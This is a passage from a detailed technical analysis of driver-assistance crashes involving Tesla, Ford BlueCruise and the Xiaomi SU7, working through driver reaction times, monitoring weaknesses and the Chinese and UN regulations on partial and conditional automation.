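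In February 2026 the judge refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In September the plaintiffs asked the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court to uphold the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still urging the court to throw it out (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

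The jury put twice as much of the blame on the driver, which resembles what researchers have found in the general public. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers and colleagues (2022) asked people to assign responsibility for such crashes. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash.

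Whether that finding fits the Tesla crashes depends on what a driver can reasonably be expected to do. McGee had plenty of time to brake and avoid the crash, and so did most of the drivers in NHTSA's 59 long-visible cases. The eight drivers who had less than two seconds are much closer to the crashes Beckers and colleagues had in mind. But if people can't reliably watch a machine that almost never needs them, blaming each driver for looking away is less reasonable than the time they had suggests. NHTSA took a similar view in 2022, when it wrote that misuse by drivers does not rule out a defect in the car, particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable. Tesla replies that no car can be foolproof. Better reaction-time data won't settle that disagreement, because it is about what carmakers owe to inattentive drivers.

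### Full Self-Driving and red lights

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after reports that cars using the system had run red lights and driven into lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

A driver who waits to see whether the car will slow for a red light has little time to brake if it doesn't. A car doing 45 mph that normally brakes for lights at 3 m/s² should start slowing about 67 metres from the line. If it doesn't, the driver has to start braking firmly, at 7 m/s², by 29 metres to stop in time. That leaves 1.9 seconds to notice that the car isn't slowing and press the brake, which is feasible with a foot over the pedal but shorter than the 2.14-second average in Level 2 experiments, where many drivers knew a failure was coming. A driver who brakes early has more time, but also interrupts the car at lights where it would have stopped by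 itself.

According to the preliminary report on a Tesla crash near Katy, Texas, in June 2026, the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The crash is therefore not evidence of how long drivers need to notice a failure and correct it.

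## Ford BlueCruise: two crashes into stopped vehicles at night in 2024

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways. It monitors their attention with a camera, whereas Autopilot measured pressure on the wheel. In February and March 2024, two drivers using BlueCruise hit stopped vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, and three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the crashes, and Ford's software rated both drivers as attentive for the last five seconds before impact.

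The NTSB reported on both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both Fords were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es. The viewing times in the table assume that nothing blocked the driver's view.

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
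| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (roadworks) |
| Stopped in the lane | Honda CR-V | Hyundai Elantra, with a Toyota Prius in front of it |
| Lighting | Street lights covering all lanes | Little direct light, in a gap between two street lights |
| Longest possible view | 396 m, about 12 s | 160 m, about 5 s |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 s | Mostly on the centre screen | Towards the windscreen, probably at a phone |
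| Last alert to look at the road | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

### San Antonio: time to stop or change lane

The Ford driver was heading home to Houston and following navigation directions to a charging station. The road was dry and straight. At 74.7 mph, or 33.4 metres per second, he had 11.9 seconds after the Honda came into view before he would reach it. Firm braking at 7 m/s² would stop the car in the distance it covered every 2.4 seconds at that speed, so he had 9.5 seconds in which to start braking. A driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to start would have stopped more than 200 metres short of the Honda.

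That calculation assumes the driver realises immediately that the Honda isn't moving. On a quiet motorway at ten at night, a car ahead is nearly always moving, and the NTSB considered looming the main cue that the Honda was stopped. Under the threshold assumed earlier, a driver would notice the looming about 142 metres away, 4.2 seconds before impact. The driver would have to start braking firmly within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. A driver who took 2.72 seconds would hit the Honda at about 45 mph.

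Steering was easier, because a 2-metre swerve takes about a second, which leaves 3.2 seconds to respond. So an attentive driver could almost certainly have avoided the Honda by changing lane, and could have stopped behind it if they had recognised that it was stationary when it was at least 5.1 seconds away.

Another driver, ahead of the Ford in a Chevrolet Cruze, did change lanes. She estimated she was doing 65 to 70 mph when she came upon the Honda and moved quickly to the right. She saw the crash in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later, so her car can't have hidden the Honda from the Ford driver until the last moment.

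Accounts conflict on whether the Honda's lights were on. In the NTSB's early account, the witness said that its tail or hazard lights were not lit. In the final report she did not recall seeing any, and neither did the Ford driver, who told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all". But police video shows the tail lights on and a hazard light flashing after the crash. Laboratory examination also found a stretched filament in one rear bulb, which is good evidence that a brake or parking light was on, because a filament stretches this way when the bulb is lit and hot at impact. The evidence that the hazard lights were on before the crash is weaker because the video starts after the collision. The hazard lights matter more, since flashing lights would have signaled to drivers that the car had probably stopped.

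### Three short looks at the road

The camera in the Ford recorded the driver's gaze five times a second. The last two columns show how much time he had left, when each look began, to start braking firmly or swerving 2 metres.

| Time before impact | Looking at | Distance at start of look | Time left to brake | Time left to steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Centre screen | 167 m | | |
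| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 120 m | 1.2 s | 2.6 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Centre screen | 107 m | | |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 53 m | Too late | 0.6 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Centre screen | 40 m | | |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road | 7 m | Too late | Too late |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total. An earlier passage of the report gives 0.4 seconds, which is apparently the length of the longest look. The first look was his last realistic chance to avoid the crash. The Honda's image grew by about an eighth during that look, which is probably enough for a driver who already suspects a stopped car to recognize one.

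He had no particular reason to suspect one. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of driving scenes. When half of the clips contained a hazard, people could usually spot it in less than half a second. When only 1% of the clips did, they missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards.

By the second look, even a prompt response would have been too late. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB also cites, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking up. The Ford driver had just looked at the screen for 1.6 seconds and had 1.6 seconds left before the crash.

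### How the camera decides that a driver is attentive

The camera sits on top of the steering column and faces the driver. Software estimates the direction of gaze from the driver's eyes and head and assigns it to a zone, such as the windscreen, instrument panel, centre screen or a side window. It classes the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windscreen.

BlueCruise first alerts the driver after they look away from the road for 5 continuous seconds. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, a message appears there first, and a chime follows 3 seconds later. If the driver is looking anywhere else, the message and chime come together. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car gives a continuous sound and a vibration, and eventually brakes to 10 km/h or stops. At 74.7 mph, a car covers 167 metres in 5 seconds and 267 metres in 8.

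The timer is the weak point because it restarts whenever the camera detects the driver looking at the windscreen for as little as 0.2 seconds. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this for an hour without an alert. In San Antonio, the software classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, on the basis of three glances of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

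Stricter rules exist. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, sets these requirements for its top scores:

| | Ford's system in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for one long look away | After 5 s | After 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added up | Counted as distraction at 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
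| Phone held near the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

It is less clear that these rules would have prevented the San Antonio crash. According to the NTSB, the driver was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That seems too high, because it includes all of the look that triggered an alert 29 seconds before impact, and nearly all of that look came before the 30 seconds began. The looks away that the data show within the last 30 seconds total 10 to 13 seconds. Under Euro NCAP's 10-second rule, the system could have detected his inattention by the time of the second alert if he had never looked at the road for a full 2 seconds in between. If he had, the count would have restarted and might not have reached 10 seconds before the crash.

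The rule for a single long look would have alerted the driver 2 or 5 seconds sooner than Ford's chime. But that chime sounded 8 seconds before impact, when he was about 267 metres away. If he had watched the road from then on, he would have had 5.6 seconds to start braking. Three seconds after the chime, he was looking at the screen again. He might have responded the same way to an earlier chime, so a system that adds up glances needs to react more strongly to the fifth lapse than to the first.

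### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the windscreen

The second driver, aged 23, was in the left lane of Interstate 95. According to the camera data, her gaze was on the windscreen for all of the last 5 seconds before the crash, and the software classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a single image from 2 seconds before impact shows her forearms on the steering wheel and a dark, rectangular object resembling a phone in her left hand.

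Investigators had another person sit in the same position in a similar Mach-E and look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The software classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The phone was outside the camera's view, and the eyes point in almost the same direction whether a driver is reading a message there or watching the road. Phone use is likely but unconfirmed, because investigators never had access to the crash driver's phone, and her records show no call or text at that moment.

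The time an attentive driver would have had is harder to work out than in the San Antonio crash. The road curved to the right over a slight crest, and the NTSB calculated a clear view of at least 160 metres. At 71 mph, the Ford's speed two seconds before the crash, a car covers that distance in 5.0 seconds, and the driver would have had to start braking firmly within 2.8 seconds to stop in time. A driver who took 2.72 seconds would have stopped just over a metre short of the stopped vehicle. At the 45 mph limit, a car covers the same distance in 7.9 seconds, and the driver would have had 6.5 seconds to start braking.

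But the view was probably not clear for that long. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had swerved out of the left lane to avoid the stopped cars. Its driver then lost control and hit the barriers further on. Two seconds before the Ford crashed, the Ford's sensors placed the Genesis in the centre lane, just past the Elantra, and in the next 0.2 seconds the Genesis moved another 0.4 metres to the right. It may therefore have blocked the view of the Elantra until only a second or so before that sensor reading. The NTSB could not establish when the Genesis changed lanes.

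If the Elantra came into view 3 seconds before impact, when it was 95 metres away, a driver at 71 mph had 0.7 seconds to start braking in time to stop. At 45 mph, the same distance would have left 3.3 seconds. Steering around the car was risky at any speed, because a Toyota Corolla was passing the stopped cars in the centre lane and the left shoulder was only 1.4 metres wide.

The NTSB concluded that the driver had adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and start to avoid it, but its reasoning depends on her driving at the speed limit. The evidence does not establish whether an attentive, sober driver going 72 mph could have avoided the crash.

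### Why cars have trouble with stopped vehicles at speed

The Ford in Philadelphia recorded what its sensors detected in the last two seconds before impact. It tracked the Genesis at 2.0 and 1.8 seconds, then reported no vehicle ahead for more than a second. At 0.4 seconds, about 15 metres away, it detected a stationary vehicle, most likely by radar alone. Its confidence was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and automatic braking required 5. The software requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, and nobody knows whether it sounded. In San Antonio, the equivalent recorder saved nothing, so investigators could establish only that the car never requested automatic braking.

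Radar detects moving vehicles well, but it can confuse a stopped car with a road sign or a bridge because all three approach at the car's own speed. Engineers therefore usually want the camera to confirm a vehicle ahead before the car brakes hard. A car travelling at 74.7 mph needs 159 metres to stop if it brakes at a comfortable 3.5 m/s². At that distance, a stopped car 1.8 metres wide looks only slightly wider than the full moon, and at night the camera may detect little more than the stopped car's lights.

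False alarms are also a problem. If a car passed 1,000 signs and bridges for every stopped vehicle in its lane, and mistook 1% of them for vehicles, it would brake needlessly ten times for each real obstacle, with traffic close behind. Requiring more certainty before braking prevents many of those false alarms, but it also means missing some stopped cars.

Ford designed the cruise control in BlueCruise so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors have already detected that vehicle moving. Both crashes happened above 65 mph. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention this limit. Owners could easily come to expect the car to stop for any stationary vehicle, because it may slow to a standstill at the end of a queue when it has been following traffic. But at 70 mph, the same car can drive straight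 at a vehicle that was already stopped when it came into view.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate system from BlueCruise. According to Ford's manual, it could detect vehicles at any speed the car could reach. But Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems using radar and a camera to detect a stationary vehicle reliably enough to brake for it in conditions like these. The organisations that rated the Mach-E had tested its emergency braking for a stopped car only at speeds up to about 50 mph.

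A US rule issued in 2024 requires most new cars, from September 2029, to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the car only has to brake automatically, with no minimum reduction in speed. Braking could still greatly reduce the risk of injury when it starts too late to prevent a crash. The NTSB estimated that if a car doing 74 mph braked as hard as possible from 146 feet (45 metres) away, it would hit at about 39 mph, and the risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%.

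### Separating alcohol from automation

Alcohol played a different part in each crash. In San Antonio, the Honda driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the Texas legal threshold. Investigators couldn't establish why his car had stopped in the middle lane. Alcohol might explain that, but not why the Ford hit it. Police saw no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver. They apparently relied on their own checks, since Texas does not automatically require blood tests after a fatal crash.

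In Philadelphia, the Ford driver was drunk. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, above the legal limit of 0.08, and thought cannabis might have worsened her impairment. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

The San Antonio crash is therefore much better evidence about supervision. The driver was apparently sober, owned the car, which had almost 12,000 miles on it, and had plenty of time to react, but he was looking at a screen. In Philadelphia, BlueCruise kept the car in its lane while the driver looked at something else, but that driver was drunk and holding a phone at 72 mph, and might well have hit the Elantra even without BlueCruise.

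The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, stemming from overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. For the Philadelphia crash, it listed alcohol first among the causes, along with distraction and overreliance. It also cited two contributing factors, the driver's speed and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise properly to the car's speed-limiting function. Drivers could leave that function off or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit, so even with it on, the car could have entered the 45 mph roadworks at 65 mph.

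### Recommendations, and the replies from Ford and NHTSA

The NTSB asked Ford to make three changes to driver monitoring in new cars. The system should add up short distractions over time, distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at a phone held in front of it, and alert drivers soon enough to keep their glances away from the road short. The NTSB also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, because drivers could switch it off, and to set tighter limits on speeding.

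The NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar driver monitoring in every new Level 2 car, along with equipment that records what the automation was doing and notifies the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford had learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the investigators. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, and Tesla reported 2,439. Tesla's cars send far more crash data than Ford's, so these counts can't show which company's drivers supervise better.

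Ford's spokesperson, quoted by ArcaMax, said the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism. Investigators found no broken part in either car, and cruise control that does not respond to a stopped vehicle at 75 mph is working as Ford designed it. The NTSB objected to the design, and called features such as the optional emergency braking "implementation deficiencies". As in the Tesla investigations, NHTSA decides whether there is a defect in the legal sense.

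Ford also said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", the reporter David Shepardson wrote after the hearing in March 2026. Ford had already released an updated version of BlueCruise, but the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the crashes would still have happened with it, according to Shepardson.

NHTSA moved its own BlueCruise investigation to a more advanced stage in January 2025, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). At the time of the hearing, it had three BlueCruise investigations open and said it would review the recommendations. It presented early results of its research on driver monitoring in November 2025, but earlier that year it had dropped a plan to propose that cars record more data on partial automation. Without such a rule, investigators of a crash like the one in San Antonio depend on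 what the manufacturer chose to record and whether the recorder worked.

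## The Xiaomi SU7 crash of March 2025: a warning seconds before a barrier

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 in China warned its driver of an obstacle, and she took over about a second later. She braked and steered, but the car still hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h (60 mph). Neither driver in the BlueCruise crashes braked or steered.

The crash killed three college students on an expressway in the eastern province of Anhui (AFP, 2025). The car was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), Xiaomi's Level 2 system for motorways, which controls speed, changes lanes and takes slip roads. According to TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data*, it was the standard SU7, which has no lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

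### What Xiaomi's log records

Xiaomi published a summary of the car's data three days after the crash. The times and readings below are from SHINE's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*.

| Clock time | Relative to the obstacle warning | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | 17 min 7 s before | NOA switched on; speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | 16 min 7 s before | Mild distraction alert |
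| 22:36:48 | 7 min 36 s before | "Please hold the steering wheel" |
| 22:44:24 | 0 s | "Obstacle ahead"; the car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | 1 s after | Driver takes over; steering wheel 22.06° left, brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | 2 s after | Steering wheel 1.06° right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | 2 to 4 s after | The car hits the barrier |
| 22:44:28 | 4 s after | Automatic emergency call triggered |

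According to Xiaomi's statement in electrive's *Xiaomi crash in China raises questions about autopilot* (2025), 97 km/h was the last speed the system could confirm before the collision, so the car may have been going slightly slower when it hit the barrier.

All of these figures come from Xiaomi. Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) reported that the company gave its data to the police on 31 March but had not yet been allowed to examine the car. Tongling set up a special investigation team, according to Jiemian, but no official findings appear to have been published. Crash reports in China are rarely public, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*, which covers a different SU7 crash.

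The log doesn't record where the driver was looking. The last attention alert listed came more than seven minutes before the obstacle warning, when the car was almost 15 kilometres back. She may have watched the road throughout, or looked away too briefly to trigger another alert.

### Two seconds or four

News outlets read the same log differently. *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), a newspaper report, puts the impact one second after the driver took over and says the car was about 64 metres from the obstacle at the warning. A car travels about that far in two seconds at 116 km/h, so the newspaper may have calculated the distance from the times. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact three seconds after the takeover. Shanghai Observer's *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025) gives the interval from warning to impact as two to four seconds. If the log drops fractions of a second, the true interval could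 be anything from just over one second to just under five.

The distance left at the warning can be estimated by assuming that the car slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h. The last three columns of the table show what would have happened if the driver had braked firmly, at 7 m/s², starting at the warning, one second later, or after the 2.72 seconds that drivers average in experiments. The calculations for these columns assume that the car did not slow before the driver braked.

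| Warning to impact | Distance left at the warning | Firm braking at once | Firm braking after 1 s | Firm braking after 2.72 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 59 m | Hits at 52 km/h | Hits at 93 km/h | Hits at 116 km/h |
| 3 s | 89 m | Stops 15 m short | Hits at 57 km/h | Hits at 115 km/h |
| 4 s | 118 m | Stops 44 m short | Stops 12 m short | Hits at 89 km/h |

If she had two seconds, she had almost no chance of avoiding the barrier by braking. A driver who braked firmly after one second would have hit it at 93 km/h, 4 km/h slower than the logged speed. To stop in time, the car would have had to brake from the instant of the warning at about 9 m/s², close to the limit of its tyres.

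If she had four seconds, firm braking would have stopped the car. The published log leaves the time she had uncertain by two seconds, so it isn't clear how much her light braking mattered.

Other details in the log don't establish how long the interval was. Losing 19 km/h takes average braking of 2.6 m/s² over two seconds but only 1.3 m/s² over four. The lower figure seems very little for a pedal pressed about a third of the way down, which suggests a shorter interval. But the emergency call was triggered at 22:44:28, and if the system responds immediately to a crash, the interval is more likely to have been longer.

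The pedal percentages don't show how hard the car braked, because braking force may not rise in proportion to pedal position. If it did, and a fully pressed pedal gave 9 m/s², then 31% would give 2.8 m/s². One second of braking at that rate would reduce the car's speed by 10 km/h, compared with 32 km/h at full braking. The reason she didn't press harder is unknown. The warning had just alerted her to an obstacle, but perhaps not to what it was or how much of the road it blocked, and she was steering at the same time.

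She reacted quickly compared with drivers in the experiments. She took about one second, which is roughly half the average for Munich drivers with 5 seconds of warning and close to the time for California's test drivers. But the timestamps are in whole seconds, so her reaction could have taken anywhere from almost zero to almost two seconds.

The warning removed the danger that nobody would notice the closed road in time, but it left the driver to control a car at 116 km/h with perhaps 60 to 120 metres of road ahead. An average driver would have needed the warning about 162 metres, or 5 seconds, before the barrier to stop from that speed, so an alert at 59 metres could be too late even for a driver who reacted very quickly.

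### Could she have steered round it?

Roadworks had closed her side of the expressway, so traffic had to cross to the opposite carriageway through a temporary opening. The concrete barrier stood at that opening, according to Shanghai Observer. A driver who swerved to avoid it therefore couldn't simply move into the next lane and carry on.

At the sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² assumed earlier, moving over one full lane and straightening up takes about 1.9 seconds, or 2.9 with a one-second reaction. If crossing to the other carriageway meant moving 10 metres sideways, it would take at least 3.2 seconds, or 4.2 with the reaction. That is slightly longer than the log's whole-second timestamps allow, even assuming that the opening was in the right place and nothing was coming the other way.

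She turned the wheel by 22 degrees, when 5.6 degrees had been enough to take the Tesla in Mountain View out of its lane. A second later the wheel was almost straight, but a car keeps its heading when the wheel is straightened. If the swerve had built up a sideways speed of 4 m/s, the car would have kept heading about 8 degrees to the left until she steered right by a similar amount. The log gives the wheel's position at only two moments, so we can't tell whether this happened.

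A driver who reads the road further ahead than the car does can avoid such a swerve. Shanghai Observer describes a professional tester, Kang Lin, who saw a damaged roadside sign while travelling at 90 km/h. The word "slow" had mostly fallen off, leaving a ring of flashing red lights. He guessed that the car would mistake it for a red traffic light and put his foot over the accelerator. When the car braked hard, he had already decided what to do and overrode it almost immediately.

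China Newsweek (2025) reported that, soon after the crash, signs on expressways in Anhui, Jiangsu and Zhejiang told drivers to switch off driving assistance before roadworks. This is sensible advice because drivers then take over while they still have plenty of time, but it depends on them seeing the sign. An engineer at the carmaker SAIC-GM-Wuling told the magazine that digital maps already mark roadworks and that carmakers' systems would use this information in future.

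### Why the car didn't brake harder

The SU7 had automatic emergency braking, but Xiaomi said the system did not respond to traffic cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *小米SU7事故后* (2025). NOA had detected an obstacle and begun to slow down, but the emergency braking did not activate. If the car had braked firmly from the moment of the warning, it would have avoided the crash on every reading of the log except the one that leaves the least time before impact.

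In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s because their motorway assistance might not adequately recognise or respond to extreme situations. It fixed them with an over-the-air software update, according to OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025). The recall doesn't establish what went wrong near Tongling.

### China's new rules

In 2025 China limited how carmakers could advertise driver assistance and release untested software updates. An official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), quoted by EVMagz, said some companies' misuse of terms like "zero takeover" had made some drivers complacent. Regulators had started work on software before the crash. *关于进一步加强智能网联汽车准入、召回及软件在线升级管理的通知*, a draft notice by MIIT and the market regulator (SAMR), proposed adding update functions to the technical information they check when approving a model.

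China has also issued a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, which MIIT announced on 2 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Li, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*, 2026). About 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have had a Level 2 system. *China drafts rule to disable assisted driving systems for inattentive drivers* (Caixin Global, 2025) links the draft to accidents like the SU7 crash, but the drafters began meeting in early 2024, more than a year before that crash. Xiaomi was one of many carmakers that helped write the draft (Internet Info Agency, *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released*, 2026).

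The detailed requirements below come from the September 2025 draft, MIIT's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025). The ministry asked for comments on a later draft in April 2026, so some of the numbers may have changed. Above 10 km/h, the car must monitor both the driver's hands and eyes:

- **Eyes off the road:** an alert within 5 seconds, a stronger one within another 3, and an order to take the steering within another 5
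- **Hands off the wheel:** an alert within 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can see that the driver is watching the road, and a stronger one within another 10

If the driver still doesn't respond, a navigation system like NOA must start bringing the car to a safe stop within another 10 seconds. A driver who looks away continuously could therefore travel for 23 seconds, or about 740 metres at 116 km/h, before that happens. As with Ford's system, looking back at the road for 0.2 seconds can end an alert. But drivers who repeatedly ignore the road would lose use of the system for at least 30 minutes, Newsgd reported.

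Navigation systems must also pass track tests, most of them at the highest speed the driver can set. In one, a brown cardboard box half a metre across lies in the lane, and the car must avoid it or slow to a safe speed before hitting it. In another, which resembles the road near Tongling, cones close the way ahead and movable barriers separate off a lane on the opposite side. The car must not hit the cones. If the system works at night, the car must repeat both tests in the dark. Systems that only keep to a lane, or change lanes when the driver asks, are exempt from both tests.

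### Would the rules have given her more time?

The advertising limits could have made her more wary of the system, and the monitoring rules might have helped her see the roadworks earlier if she was looking away, but neither would have made the warning come sooner. Even under the monitoring rules, a driver can look away for almost 5 seconds without an alert, and the car covers 160 metres in that time.

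The roadworks test is more promising. Before the main run, the testers record the car's speed as it passes a roadworks sign and a sign showing that the road narrows. The car then approaches the cones at that speed, so a car that slows for the signs gives its driver more time. If the SU7 had been doing 80 km/h when it issued the warning 59 metres from the barrier, a driver who braked firmly after one second would have stopped a metre or two short of the barrier.

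The test doesn't require an early warning, though. *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025), the drafting notes from the National Technical Committee of Auto Standardization, allows a car to pass by automatic emergency braking. At 120 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² can wait until it is 2.4 seconds from the cones before braking. It could therefore pass without warning the driver any sooner than the SU7 may have done. A late warning would be fine at a closure the car recognises, because the car would stop by itself. But a car trained to recognise cones and boxes might miss a concrete barrier, and then its driver would be no better off.

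One clause in the draft requires the design to allow for the driver's reaction time when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle, so that the driver can intervene safely at any moment. A warning two seconds before a barrier at 116 km/h would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. But the clause sets no minimum number of seconds and leaves carmakers to explain how their design complies.

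## Ten seconds to hand over: UN Regulation No. 157 and the cars built to it

A car with conditional automation approved under UN Regulation No. 157 must give its driver a minimum amount of warning, a requirement that applied to none of the cars in the crashes above. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on a motorway while the driver does something else. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself.

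The regulation dates from June 2020 and entered into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. At first it limited these systems to 60 km/h, which on a motorway confined them to slow traffic. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes by itself during an automatic stop. The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

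### From the request to a standstill

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The table shows what happens if the driver ignores one. The times in the last row assume steady braking at 4 m/s² from the ten-second mark.

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, shuts off films and games on its own screens, and keeps driving |
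| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Changes the warning again, switches on the hazard lights and begins to brake, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
| About 14 s from 60 km/h, or 19 s from 130 km/h | Comes to a standstill |

The regulation calls the automatic stop a minimum-risk manoeuvre. The car should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. It may slow down during the first ten seconds, but it must not stop completely unless it has to, for example because something is blocking the road. After a severe fault, such as a brake failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately, so the driver doesn't always get ten seconds.

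The driver may stop watching the road but must stay in the seat, belted and available to take over. The car must detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it must request a takeover. With the ten seconds allowed for the handover, a driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h could travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres, before the car begins to stop. That would be extremely dangerous in a partly automated car, but a car built to Regulation No. 157 is supposed to handle the traffic in the meantime.

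A driver who does respond can end the automation well before the ten seconds are up. They only have to take hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms that they are attentive, for instance because they are looking mainly at the road ahead. The car may not then switch to ordinary lane centring or cruise control, so the driver has to steer and control the speed from that moment, although automatic emergency braking must stay on.

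### What the car must see coming

Ten seconds is a long way at motorway speed, much further than the sensors have to reach.

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 10 s | 167 m | 361 m |
| Distance to stop afterwards at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total | 201 m | 524 m |
| Minimum range of the forward sensors | 46 m | 150 m |
| Time to cover that range | 2.8 s | 4.2 s |
| Distance to stop at 5 m/s² | 28 m | 130 m |
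| Time left for the car to react before braking at 5 m/s² | 1.1 s | 0.5 s |

The regulation separates planned events from unplanned ones. A planned event is one known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the car's route. The car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can stop before the event if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, it must make the request at least 524 metres ahead. Sensors with the minimum range don't reach that far, so the car needs a map.

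Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling off a lorry. The car has to request a takeover as soon as it detects one, however close the event is. If a car doing 130 km/h first detects a blocked lane at 150 metres, the driver has about 4 seconds before reaching it. An average driver who took 2.72 seconds and then braked at 7 m/s² would hit the obstacle at about 87 km/h. The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which the system can operate. Neither Ford's BlueCruise in San Antonio nor Xiaomi's system at the roadworks in Anhui had to meet this requirement.

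Under the regulation, a collision is imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent it. The car must then brake as hard as necessary, and it may swerve if that is at least as safe as braking. It may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. If the driver's input creates an imminent risk of collision, the car may reduce or ignore that input. That could help a driver who looks up from a film and steers towards a car in the next lane. But manufacturers don't have to provide this protection, and it ends when the automation switches off.

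All of this depends on the car detecting the hazard. The regulation says that a single lapse in perception should not lead to danger, and it leaves manufacturers to show how they achieve that. If a Level 3 car misses a stopped lorry, it will not issue a takeover request, so the driver gets no ten-second warning and could legitimately be watching a film. Silent failures should be much rarer in these cars, but a driver is even less likely to catch one.

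### How careful is a careful driver?

The regulation prohibits an active system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To help decide which collisions are preventable, an annex describes two computer models of a competent and careful human driver. Both models assume that the driver is already attentive and doesn't first have to stop another activity, such as reading.

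One of them, usually called the competent and careful driver model, works through a cut-in (another vehicle moving into the lane just ahead) as follows:

1. It ignores the other vehicle as long as it stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane.
2. Once the vehicle goes beyond that, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
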